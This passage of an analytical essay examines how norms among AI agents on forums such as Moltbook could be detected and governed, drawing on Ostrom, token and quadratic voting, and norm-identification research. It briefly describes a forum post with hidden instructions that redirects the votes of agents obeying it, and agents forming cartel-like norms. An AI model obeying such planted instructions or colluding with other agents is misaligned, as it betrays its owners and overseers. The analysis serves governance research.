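Her earlier *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), on arbitration in the grain and feed trade, raises a different problem. Merchants often overlook a late delivery or adjust a price to keep a good relationship going, but they don't want an arbitrator to impose the same leniency once the relationship has broken down. A court would misunderstand them if it turned that leniency into a rule. The same mistake is possible with agents, who may tolerate occasional flooding of a forum by a useful contributor without accepting a right to flood.

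Defenders of custom reply that the UCC's official comments accept a usage that the great majority of decent dealers observe, even if some others refuse. They add that the UCC's definition covers a usage in a single place, so variation between regions doesn't rule out local customs. They also point out that the associations had most reason to debate practices that caused trouble, so their minutes may make merchants look more divided than they were.

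Richard Craswell offered a more fundamental reply in *Do Trade Customs Exist?* (2000). Experienced merchants might agree on what is reasonable in a particular case without being able to state a general rule, much as fluent speakers recognise a bad sentence without knowing the grammar. On this view, merchants will disagree when a committee asks them for a rule, but they may give an arbitrator consistent answers about a specific late shipment.

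This reply defends custom as a guide to individual disputes, but less so as a basis for general rules. A forum's agents might all recognise a dangerous command when they see one and still describe the norm in conflicting ways. A governance body could then consult them about particular cases, but any general rule it wrote would be partly its own invention. Much the same happened with Bernstein's merchants, whose associations wrote trade rules that reflected their own choices as well as existing practices.

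### Ostrom's fishers and the right to make rules

Courts usually consider a custom after a dispute has begun. The communities that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied made, monitored and enforced their own rules for resources such as pastures, irrigation water and fish. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked in small boats. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, and the uncertainty raised everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative then spent about a decade experimenting with a way to share the spots.

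Each September the fishers list everyone eligible and name all the usable sites, spaced so that one boat's nets don't block the fish from the next. They draw lots for a starting site. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May one site west, so all of them get a fair chance at the migrating fish. Cheating is easy to spot because a fisher who has waited for a good site will be there to find any intruder. An official in Ankara could hardly have designed this rotation, which depends on detailed knowledge of the sites and the fish.

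The fishers also had a simple link to the authorities, as they endorsed the annual list and deposited it with the mayor and the local police. National law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and the cooperative's leaders relied on this to justify their role. Fishers at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia had their own rules too, but Canadian federal officials did not recognise these rules and treated the waters as open to any licensed boat. Ostrom thought this lack of recognition put the rules at risk.

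Ostrom derived eight principles from many such cases that long-lasting institutions tend to share. The left column below follows the list in *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the principles to AI. The right column applies each one to an agent forum.

| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean on an agent forum |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | A reliable list of member agents and their owners |
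| Rules that fit local conditions | Warnings that reflect the attacks agents actually meet |
| Those affected can take part in changing the rules | Members can propose and contest changes |
| Monitors answer to the users | Members can challenge a moderator's conduct |
| Graduated sanctions | A reproach, then a posting limit, then suspension |
| Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Someone decides promptly whether a post broke a rule |
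| Outside authorities respect the right to self-govern | The platform and regulators leave a working rule alone unless they have a stated reason |
| Nested layers | A submolt sets its own rules within those of the whole site |

Participation and outside recognition are the most directly relevant to the missing channel. Participation addresses Hart's problem of static rules by giving members a way to change them on purpose. Recognition stops the authorities from undoing those changes.

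Laboratory work gives the idea some support. *AgentCity* (2026) cites experiments by Ostrom and colleagues in which people shared a resource. Groups reached 37 per cent of the possible efficiency without communication, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions on themselves. These figures don't isolate the benefit of making one's own rules, because the more efficient groups could also talk. The participants were also people playing for their own money, unlike AI agents.

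### Proposals for agent communities

Several researchers have tried to apply Ostrom's work to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to resources such as data sets, computing power and the trained weights of a model. It interprets outside recognition as legal recognition for the trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences through which people can govern these resources. The proposal needs no new legal status for AI because its community consists of people and organisations. OpenClaw already has a foundation, whose statutes could in principle give the community a formal role in making rules.

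*AgentCity* proposes a constitution for up to 1,000 agents with many owners. Smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, would enforce its laws, and the human owners would remain accountable. The paper's survey of earlier systems includes a five-agent replication of Ostrom's experiments and Project Sid, where norms emerged among 1,000 agents. In all the earlier systems, one organisation owned every agent and could impose any rule, so they can't show whether agents with unconnected owners would follow rules that no owner can impose alone.

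In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), thirty agents built on language models can choose who governs them. An agent may volunteer as the centre of a group, step down, or join and leave other centres, and a centre may exploit its members. Some runs begin with one randomly chosen agent in charge of all thirty. A period counts as *polycentric* if at least two groups of workable size exist side by side. Members respond to bad government mainly by leaving, which was hardly an option for fishers with homes and boats in Alanya. For agents, leaving may be a fairly good substitute for voting, but only if they have somewhere else to go. An agent that leaves Moltbook would find few forums of comparable size.

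*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) makes weaker use of Ostrom. It scores each possible action as a weighted sum of how well the action complies with rules drawn from her eight principles, minus a weighted sum of the probabilities of being sanctioned. This may produce simulated characters that behave like rule-followers. But Ostrom's principles describe how a community makes and keeps its rules, and here the designer chooses the weights. An agent could score highly without taking part in changing a rule.

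*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the identity registries and reputation systems needed for polycentric governance, by which it means several independent authorities working within one domain, are largely immature. Most real deployments lack them, so agents and their operators have to work out for themselves whom they are dealing with. In Alanya, the fishers knew everyone on the list by sight, and without that knowledge they could not have kept anyone to a place in the rotation.

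A community could also govern itself well in pursuit of bad ends. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* warns that institutions can improve a group's performance without directing it towards desirable purposes. *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that norms that agents set up themselves could amount to a cartel. A cartel could satisfy most of Ostrom's principles, because they concern members' ability to maintain their own arrangement.

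### MoltDAO and voting with tokens

The most direct way for a community to make rules is to vote. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages money or software by voting. A blockchain records the votes and sometimes carries out the decisions automatically. Members usually vote with tokens, digital units that people can buy and sell.

Ruan describes MoltDAO, a project in which both humans and agents could make proposals and vote. Each vote counted in proportion to the voter's holdings of USDC, a digital token tied to the US dollar. MoltDAO ran on Base Sepolia, a test network where tokens have no real value. Ruan classes it as a hackathon prototype with no documented sustained use.

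Devfolio's *MoltDAO* (2026) describes a project of the same name, built for a hackathon in February 2026, which may or may not be the one Ruan examined. Its agents monitor a forum, argue about proposals and cast votes backed by a stake, and the page promotes them as delegates for token holders who lack the time to vote. Neither project appears to have left a public trace of later activity, so MoltDAO probably never got past a prototype. ClawHub's *JOULE DAO* describes a similar scheme, in which agents earn tokens for useful work and both agents and humans use the tokens to govern. ClawHub's security check flags the JOULE DAO add-on as suspicious and recommends reviewing it before use.

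Voting by tokens tends to concentrate power even when the voters are people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews research on DAOs and reports that token-based voting is the most centralised of the systems compared, and that participation is low in all of them. An analysis of more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, two large blockchain-based financial services, found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes. Agents could raise participation by making voting less work, but they could also concentrate power further if a few sophisticated agents came to dominate.

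Quadratic voting tries to limit the power of wealth by making each extra vote on the same question cost more than the last. Casting *n* votes costs *n*² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. Members can show that they care strongly about an issue, but overwhelming everyone else quickly becomes expensive, since 100 votes cost 10,000 credits.

The weakness is that the price depends on who counts as one voter. If the same person splits the hundred votes equally over ten identities, each identity casts ten votes for 100 credits, and the total falls to 1,000. In general, splitting *n* votes equally over *k* identities costs

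k × (n/k)² = n²/k.

An owner with 88 accounts, the average in Wiz's data, could cast one vote from each of 76 accounts and two from each of the other 12, and get the same hundred votes for 124 credits. If the community gave each account, say, 100 free credits instead of selling them, each account could cast ten votes on a question, and the owner would have 880 votes without paying anything.

In conviction voting, members place tokens behind a proposal, and the weight of those tokens grows each day they stay there. Suppose that a day's weight is the number of tokens plus 90 per cent of the previous day's weight. A member who backs a proposal with 100 tokens has a weight of 100 on the first day, 190 on the second and about 613 on the ninth. A richer member who places 300 tokens against it on the eighth day has only 570 on the ninth. This prevents someone from deciding a vote overnight by buying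 tokens. But the richer member leads by about 813 to 651 on the tenth day, so the system only delays the advantage of wealth.

Ruan, who recommends quadratic and conviction voting as protection against capture by powerful companies, acknowledges that all three systems have failed in practice.

| System | How votes count | Effect of splitting one holding over ten identities | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
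| Token voting | One vote per token | None | Control by the largest holders |
| Quadratic voting | *n* votes cost *n*² credits | 100 votes cost 1,000 credits instead of 10,000 | Sybil attacks at Gitcoin Grants, a fund for software projects |
| Conviction voting | Weight grows while tokens stay behind a proposal | None | Collapse in participation at 1Hive, an online community |

Choosing between token voting and quadratic voting is awkward for agents. Because token voting ignores identity, it withstands fake identities but also lets the richest owner win. Quadratic voting limits the richest owner only if the community can tell which accounts belong to the same owner. Only about 7 per cent of Moltbook's registered agents have a verified owner, so quadratic voting among accounts there would be easy to manipulate.

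### Whether agents should have a say

The main objection to giving agents a vote is that they may have no interests to protect. Fishers lose income under a bad rule, but when a forum of agents adopts one, any loss falls on the agents' owners. Those owners can already lobby the platform, complain to a regulator or vote in elections. Giving an agent a vote would count its owner twice, and an owner with 88 agents would be counted 89 times.

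One of the MoltDAO projects fits this objection. Its developer told Devfolio that the agents' contributions were generic at first and became specific after the developer fed details of investments, trading routes and costs into their prompts. The agents argued about whatever the developer had given them, so it is hard to say that their votes expressed a view of their own.

Supporters of recognition base their argument on what agents may have learned, so it holds whether or not agents have interests. Courts consider trade usage, the customary practice of a trade, because it helps explain what a contract meant, and merchants don't need a seat in the legislature for their customs to count. Agents that have received hundreds of harmful commands may likewise have developed a practice for handling them that is worth adopting. A governance body could treat that practice as evidence without giving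 any agent a vote.

Agents' lack of interests still weakens this evidence. The rotation at Alanya deserved some trust because fishers who chose badly would have caught less. Agents that settle on a useless precaution don't suffer for it and may keep it indefinitely. Owners correct some of these habits by changing or abandoning agents that cost them money. But they can respond only to problems they notice, and they are least likely to notice habits that slightly inconvenience everyone.

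A different reply is that owners aren't fully represented. Most registered agents on Moltbook have no verified owner, and many owners probably don't know which norms their agents follow there. Their general right to complain is of little use if they don't know what is happening. This is a good reason to inform owners and ask for their views, but not to let agents vote for themselves. One vote per verified owner would represent owners better, and the owner of 88 accounts would get only one vote.

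Owners might still prefer to vote through their agents. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes how agents on the UOMI Network vote on behalf of token holders, following rules set in advance. This works for predictable questions, such as whether to raise a fee. But preset rules are unlikely to cover a norm that has just emerged, so the agent would have to guess or ask its owner.

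*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that people could lose control of DAOs if agents do most of the work. Agents confined to one organisation may miss changes in the outside world, and so may owners who trust them too much. Malicious actors could also manipulate an agent that is perfectly aligned with its owner. One forum post with hidden instructions could change the votes of every agent that reads and obeys them.

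It is hard to check whether agents vote as people would, because the answer can depend on whether one counts tokens or people. *DAO-AI* (2025) does both when it compares an AI voter's choices with those of human voters. Suppose one member with 60 tokens votes yes and four members with 10 tokens each vote no. An AI that votes yes agrees with 60 per cent of the tokens but only 20 per cent of the people. A developer who reported only the first figure could make an agent that sides with the member with the most tokens look representative.

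Ostrom's principle also refers to those affected, who include people with no account on the forum, such as a cartel's customers or someone whose personal data an agent posts. A vote of the members is therefore not enough to justify recognising a practice.

Finally, some agents might one day have interests of their own. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a robust form of agency, either of which could make their interests matter morally. If their interests do matter, it would be wrong to treat their preferences only as evidence about what suits their owners. But giving each agent an equal vote would still protect them poorly, because an owner could easily gain votes by copying an agent. Human legislatures protect children without giving them a vote, by restricting what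 others may do to them and by appointing people to speak for them. Agents could be protected in similar ways, without rewarding whoever ran the most copies.

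## Whether a norm among agents can be detected and stated reliably

Before a governance body can adopt a practice among agents, prohibit it or just learn from it, somebody has to put the practice into words. On the forum where agents warn each other about strangers' commands, this would mean reducing thousands of posts and replies to a sentence such as "agents should not run commands from strangers". A mistake here could lead to a rule based on one owner's script, or on a habit that a language model picked up in training.

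Computer scientists studied this problem well before agents ran on language models. Some worked on norm identification, in which a program joins an unfamiliar system and tries to infer its norms by watching. Others worked on norm synthesis, in which a program writes new norms to prevent trouble it has observed.

| Method | What it starts from | What it produces | Test setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
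| Inference from sanctions | A record of events, and a list of actions that count as sanctions | Candidate norms, which other agents confirm or reject | A simulated park and restaurant |
| Bayesian identification | Candidate norms, agents' goals and possible plans, and assumed rates of compliance and punishment | Odds for each candidate against there being no norms | Movement through a network of 35 points |
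| Synthesis from conflicts | A definition of conflict, and a grammar for writing norms | A set of norms meant to prevent the conflicts | A simulated traffic junction and online community |

### Looking at what comes before a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, described an agent that works out the norms of a park without being told them. The agent watches for sanctions, such as one agent shouting at another, and looks for what regularly happens just before them. If shouting tends to follow littering, the agent infers a norm against littering.

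Obligations are harder to infer, because the sanction follows something that did *not* happen. A later version of the method handles them in a simulated restaurant where customers should tip:

1. The agent records what customers and waiters do.
2. When a waiter scolds a customer, the agent takes the last few events before the scolding, for example "order, eat, pay, depart".
3. It looks for sequences that often precede a scolding, such as "pay, depart".
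4. It searches the visits without a scolding for longer sequences that contain the same events. If these run "pay, tip, depart", the missing event is the tip.
5. It asks a nearby agent whether tipping is a norm there.

The restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and four waiters who scolded some of the non-tippers. When the agent looked at only one event before each scolding, tipping was its only candidate norm in 5 per cent of attempts. When it looked at five events, this rose to 85 per cent. Several candidates often fit the record equally well, so the agent asks a neighbour, although the neighbour could lie.

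When the waiters stopped punishing for a while, the agents soon deleted the norm from their lists. This is sensible for a newcomer who only wants to avoid punishment, but it is a serious weakness for an observer, because a norm that everyone obeys produces no sanctions and would be dropped from the record. Moltbook would be a difficult case, since its agents hardly ever downvote.

### Counting compliance as evidence

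Agents also reveal norms through what they avoid. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), the online version of an older paper by Oren and Meneguzzi, uses knowledge of agents' plans to infer norms without waiting for a sanction. If agents could reach their goals through a certain place but never go there, a norm may prohibit entering it. In its simplest form, the method must assume that no agent ever breaks a norm.

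Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combined both kinds of evidence. Their program starts with a list of candidate norms and gives each one odds against the hypothesis that there are no norms. After every observation, it updates them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm exists ÷ probability if there are no norms).

Suppose an agent has four equally good routes to its goal, and two of them pass through a place that a candidate norm prohibits. With no norms, each route has a probability of 0.25. If the norm exists and agents comply 99 per cent of the time, each permitted route has a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 0.50. Seeing an agent take a permitted route therefore roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists. Ten independent observations of this kind raise the odds about 970-fold, while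 a single trip along a prohibited route divides the odds by 100.

The program treats sanctions in the same way, but the result depends heavily on how often it assumes violations are punished. In the experiments, observers noticed 99 per cent of violations and punished 99 per cent of those they noticed. At those rates, one unpunished violation divides the odds by about 50. On a forum where only one violation in ten drew a reproach, an unpunished violation should lower the odds by only 10 per cent. Anyone using the method on a real forum would first have to estimate that rate.

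The test used simulated agents moving between 35 connected points, with 50 repetitions. Cranefield and colleagues measured precision, the share of the learner's plans that complied with the true norms, and recall, the share of compliant plans it still considered open. These are the averages after 20 observations:

| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
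| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 65% | 96% | 67% | 85% |
| From sanctions | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| From plans | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Bayesian method clearly did best, although the test norms came from its own formal language, which may have helped it. With 1 per cent violations, its precision was already 63 per cent after a single observation, and about a third of its plans still broke a norm after longer observation. Watching longer therefore made the learner less cautious but not much more compliant.

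The learner would also be a poor source for reports on which norms exist. The scenario had only seven norms, but the learner adopted the 18 most likely candidates, even if some were less likely than there being no norm. A newcomer loses little by following norms that don't exist, but a governance body that received the list would have to work out which of the 18 were real.

Some of the extra norms may be restatements. If only two routes lead from one place to another, one through B and one through C, then "don't go through B" and "go through C" require the same behaviour, and observation can't distinguish them. They would differ if someone opened a third route, which the first norm would allow and the second would forbid. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) proves more generally that in some systems a new agent can't tell by observation which of two sets of norms is in force.

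*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a later Bayesian paper, speeds up learning by having each agent also assume that all the others know the same norms and plan accordingly. The agent can then learn the norms without guessing what everyone believes. An outside detector can't make that assumption, because it has to find out whether the agents share a norm at all.

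### Writing norms from conflicts

*Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, presents IRON, a program that looks for conflicts instead of existing norms. In a simulated traffic junction, where conflicts are collisions, IRON compares the scene of each collision with the moment before and writes a norm that might have prevented it, such as "stop if a car on your left is heading to your right". It announces the norm to the cars and scores it on effectiveness, which rises when cars obey the norm and don't collide, and necessity, which rises when cars break it and collide. IRON merges norms with high scores into more general ones and drops those with low scores.

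The scores depend on how the designer weighs the outcomes. In the traffic test, a violation that caused a collision counted twice as much as a harmless one. If cars broke a norm seven times and three of the violations caused collisions, the norm's necessity score for that period would be 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. In a later study of an online community, harmless violations counted double instead, so the same record would score 3/(3 + 8), or about 0.27.

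When cars broke norms 30 per cent of the time, IRON arrived at a stable set of norms in all 100 simulations, and these norms prevented collisions as long as cars complied. In a typical run, it ended up with four norms, and cars crossed in 27 steps on average, compared with 46 under traffic lights. IRON still succeeded when cars broke the norms half the time and failed completely only above 80 per cent. However, 100 simulations produced about 20 different sets of norms. If that many sets can prevent collisions, a record of collisions can't show which one drivers already follow.

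IRON's successors also generate new norms. *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues) aims for smaller and simpler sets of norms, while *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) looks for norms that rational agents would probably adopt. Such programs could help a governing body draft a rule, but they don't show what a community already expects of its members.

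The online community comes closest to a forum like Moltbook. In *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues simulated ten users who posted, viewed and complained about content. A post counted as a conflict if it had at least ten views and a large enough share of them led to complaints. In a group of seven ordinary users and three spammers, IRON produced three norms, each forbidding one of the spammers to post spam.

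When ordinary users complained about no more than 20 per cent of the spam they saw, IRON never produced a norm. Norms began to appear at complaint rates of 25 to 30 per cent. If all ten users viewed posts equally often, those rates would equal complaints on roughly 17 to 21 per cent of all views of spam. Downvotes on Moltbook are far too rare to reach that level, so a detector of this kind would probably find no norms there unless it could also recognise critical replies.

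Morales and colleagues also point out that when a user posts no spam, IRON can't determine whether the user is obeying a norm or never wanted to post any. Similarly, an agent that never runs strangers' commands may be following a norm or may never have been inclined to run them.

### What language models can learn from watching

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews norm detection and still describes Bayesian inference, plan recognition and similar techniques. Older programs needed a ready-made signal of reproach. Language models could remove this obstacle because they can recognise a reproach in ordinary prose, but two experiments from late 2026 suggest that they can't yet reliably work out which norm lies behind it.

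In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a newcomer agent to a small group of agents discussing exam questions. The group had an arbitrary norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others refused to share their reasoning. A newcomer that could only look back at the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm. It did better with an extra component that edited its messages to fit the group's, but success varied greatly with the type of norm and the model behind the component.

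Wynn and colleagues then gave the group habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the only norm was to include a particular symbol, but members also used another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The model's description of the norm made all four compulsory. Components that attended to refusals copied fewer of the habits, but models went on copying them even when the researchers penalised the copying. A detector with this fault might report that the forum requires agents to warn about commands and to end every post with a joke about lobsters, even if only the warnings are enforced.

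*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newcomer agents in simulated places such as cafés and clothing shops. Each place had one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. A red X marked any agent that had just broken the norm. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn, then had to complete tasks in new situations without updating its beliefs. The best language model completed the task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. This score doesn't directly measure how well the model could state the norm, since a model might describe a norm correctly and still break it.

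The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others punished, and further training in NormGym hardly improved this. This is a problem for detecting norms from logs, because a detector that only reads a forum can learn only from sanctions against other agents. A detector could instead post on the forum and see what draws a reproach, but it would then influence the norm it was supposed to record.

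### An invented example with 200 agents

Even a detector that reads every reply correctly has to decide how much the replies prove. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 agents each come across a risky post on the forum, and 60 of them warn others about it. If the forum has a norm of warning, we would expect 30 per cent of agents to warn, and if it has none, 10 per cent. Each warning is then three times as likely with a norm as without one, and each silence is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, times as likely. If all the agents act independently, the whole record is

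3⁶⁰ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹³

times as likely with a norm.

But suppose the 200 agents belong to 20 owners with ten agents each. Agents with the same owner probably share a model and instructions, so their reactions are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, learning that one of an owner's agents warned raises the chance that another did from 30 to 65 per cent. The second warning therefore adds less information than the first. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of observations by 1 plus the correlation times the number of *other* agents in the group:

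200/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36.

Thirty per cent of 36 is about 11 warnings, so the likelihood ratio is 3¹¹ × (0.7/0.9)²⁵, or about 330. An observer who had put the odds of a norm at 1 to 9 beforehand should now put them at about 37 to 1. The correction is rough, but it shows how quickly the evidence weakens when agents have more in common.

| How the agents are related | What 200 observations are worth | How many times likelier the record is with a norm | Odds of a norm, starting from 1 to 9 |
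| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 200 | 2 × 10¹³ | Over a trillion to 1 |
| 20 owners, correlation 0.5 | 36 | 330 | 37 to 1 |
| 20 owners, each owner's agents always react alike | 20 | 22 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Four models with 50 agents each, correlation 0.5 | 8 | About 3 | About 1 to 3 |

In the last row, the norm is less likely than not to exist, even with the same 60 warnings. To know which row applies, the observer needs to know who owns each agent and which model it runs on. On Moltbook, where most agents have no verified owner, an outsider couldn't make the correction with any confidence.

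The assumption that 10 per cent of agents would warn without a norm matters just as much. If 20 per cent would, the figure of 330 falls to about 3. If 30 per cent would, it falls to 1, and the record is no evidence for or against a norm, however many agents took part. Agents on a cautious model might well warn at that rate in isolation. The odds of 37 to 1 therefore compare a norm only with an alternative in which warnings are rare, and they don't rule out a shared disposition from training.

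### Separating a norm from shared training

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes training as a kind of "pre-enforcement", because it makes a model less likely to write harmful or uncooperative text before the model joins any community. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from interaction and can't be explained by the individual components. Together these suggest checking how the agents behave alone, to help separate the effects of training from those of interaction.

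In an isolation run, an experimenter would show the risky post to a fresh copy of each agent, with the same model and instructions, on an otherwise empty forum. If 30 per cent of the copies still warn, their training or instructions explain the warnings. If only 10 per cent do, something on the forum causes the difference. About 62 independent runs with the forum and 62 without it would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The experimenter would have to repeat the runs for every major model on the forum, since results from one model are weak evidence about another.

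A fresh copy has no memories, though, and an agent that has learned a norm may follow it even when alone. The experimenter should therefore also run copies that keep their memories of the forum. If these warn more often than the fresh ones, the agents have learned something there, but it may not be a norm. They may have learned only that such commands steal passwords, much as someone who hears that the water is contaminated will boil it whatever the neighbours do or think.

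Bicchieri's definition suggests also testing what happens when the agents' expectations of each other change. An experimenter could start several copies of the same agent from the same saved state and vary only the earlier threads they see. In some threads, other agents usually warn about risky posts, and in others, agents criticise those who stay silent. The table gives the share of copies that would warn if each explanation were perfectly true, again with invented numbers.

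| What the copies have seen | Shared disposition | Convention | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others warn and criticise silence | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Others warn, but nobody criticises silence | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Others rarely warn, but say that agents should | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Others rarely warn, and nobody minds | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Real results would be messier, and different models might show different patterns. This design compares each agent with copies of itself, so whatever caution the agent learned in training is the same in all four conditions and can't explain a difference between them.

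Other agents' warnings could still work as information about danger. The experimenter could check this by adding clear proof that a command is harmless. An agent that responds only to danger should then stop warning, while one that follows a norm against strangers' commands is more likely to object anyway. This check isn't conclusive either, because the norm might include an exception for verified commands.

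If agents criticized others for staying silent about a risky command, that would be some evidence of a norm. Training in caution about code could easily lead an agent to warn about the command, but it is less clear why it would lead an agent to criticize a bystander who neither ran nor recommended anything. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites work by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents developed higher-order rules of this kind, such as punishing those who fail to punish a violation.

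Outsiders who have only the logs can't run these experiments. Owners can copy their own agents, and a platform such as Moltbook could use a harmless test command and randomly vary which earlier threads agents see. Without such help, an observer can look for natural experiments. If agents on the same model warn often in one submolt and rarely in another, their shared model can't explain the difference, although different owners or topics might.

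### Choosing the right words

Even if the experiments show that there is a norm, the observer still has to word it, and the sentence at the start of this section goes further than the evidence. Sixty warnings show that agents object when someone *posts* a stranger's command. They don't show whether agents run such commands, because that happens on their owners' machines and isn't visible on the forum. "Agents should warn others about strangers' commands" would be closer to the evidence.

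Several other statements of the norm would also fit the evidence. It might cover all commands, only those from unknown accounts, or only those that ask for a password. An observer can choose between these versions by finding posts that one covers and another doesn't. If a well-known OpenClaw maintainer posts a command and nobody objects, the norm probably doesn't cover all commands.

The best way to check a sentence that states a norm is to test whether someone can use it to make predictions. An observer could write the sentence using the first half of the logs and give it to someone who hasn't read the forum. That person would then predict which posts in the second half drew a reproach. If the predictions are poor, either the wording is wrong or the practice is too loose for any single sentence to describe. NormGym similarly tests what a model has learned by using a shop the model hasn't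 seen before.

### Testing the detectors themselves

Measuring how often a detector is right would take a blind trial with many small communities of agents, because an experiment on a single forum can't show it. All the communities would use the same mix of models. The researchers would let a norm develop in some and confirm it with the controls above. In others, they would give every agent the same instruction, so that the agents behave alike without a norm, and they would leave the rest alone. The detectors would have to identify, from the logs alone, which communities have a norm and what it is.

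*Reading the Room* and *NormGym* tested newcomers only in communities that had a norm, so their results can't show how often a model would report a norm where none exists. That may be the more important number for a governance body. Suppose only ten of every 100 suspicious patterns are real norms, in line with the earlier odds of 1 to 9. A detector that recognises 90 per cent of real norms and wrongly reports 20 per cent of the other patterns would produce nine correct reports and 18 false ones. For two in three reports to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

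## How a detected norm could be brought to a decision

A governance body that received the 27 reports in the last example, nine correct and 18 false, would have to sort them before acting on any. Some senders would also lie. Two institutions have dealt with both problems for decades. NASA collects reports of aviation hazards and warns whoever can remove them, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) turns engineers' practices into technical standards. Agent communities could borrow from both, but each relies on conditions that a forum like Moltbook lacks.

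### How pilots' reports reach a regulator

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

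The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then agreed to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system has operated since April 1976, and anyone may use it to report a hazard. The reports go to NASA because the FAA expected people to report more freely if the regulator couldn't identify them.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and combine reports of the same event. They may phone the reporter with questions, then remove every identifying detail and destroy the original. If a report reveals a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that can fix it. After one alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X. From 2014 to 2023, ASRS received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports.

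Reporters also get limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency imposes no penalty for a violation if it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must have filed the report within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation.

This arrangement depends on licences. Pilots can lose theirs, so immunity is worth the trouble of reporting, and they can't escape the five-year condition by coming back under a new name. On Moltbook, an owner can register another agent. Immunity would also mean little to owners unless a regulator could otherwise penalise them. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics who largely agree on what a safe flight looks like, but nobody has comparable experience in judging norms among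 agents.

### How internet engineers decide without voting

At the IETF, an engineer posts a draft, a working group discusses it, and its chair judges whether there is "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. If a hundred participants want to proceed and five warn that a protocol will congest the network, there is no consensus until the group has dealt with the warning. The group may accept the drawback, but it owes the objectors its reasons, and they can appeal.

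The same principle protects against recruited crowds. In Resnick's example, an engineer who has lost an argument gets a hundred people to post in support. The chair asks each one for new information and gets no reply, so the decision stands. The principle would suit an agent forum, where nobody can reliably count the members, because an owner with 88 accounts would gain nothing from numbers alone.

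But the defence works only if the recruits have nothing to say. Agents built on language models would each send the chair a fluent reply within seconds, and many of the replies would probably repeat each other. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents, including OpenClaw agents, deliberate on behalf of their owners. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their owners began with the same phrase. A chair dealing with agents could therefore count distinct arguments and ask for evidence that others can check, such as a log of harm the norm has caused. Asking for such evidence resembles the IETF's preference for working software ("running code") over theoretical designs.

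The IETF is also slow compared with agents, which can develop a common practice within days. Resnick's document, which gives guidance and sets no technical standard, existed as a draft by 18 March 2013. The IETF's *Last Call* (2013) invited final comments by 4 November, and its *Document Action* (2014) records the document's approval in April 2014, more than 13 months after the draft.

### Who may submit a norm

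Suppose a researcher finds that agents on the forum warn each other not to run strangers' commands, and wants a governance body to consider the practice. Agents, their owners and the platform could also report it. Agents encounter the attacks first, owners can see what agents do on their machines, and the platform has account data that outsiders lack. A channel should probably accept reports from all four, since each would miss something.

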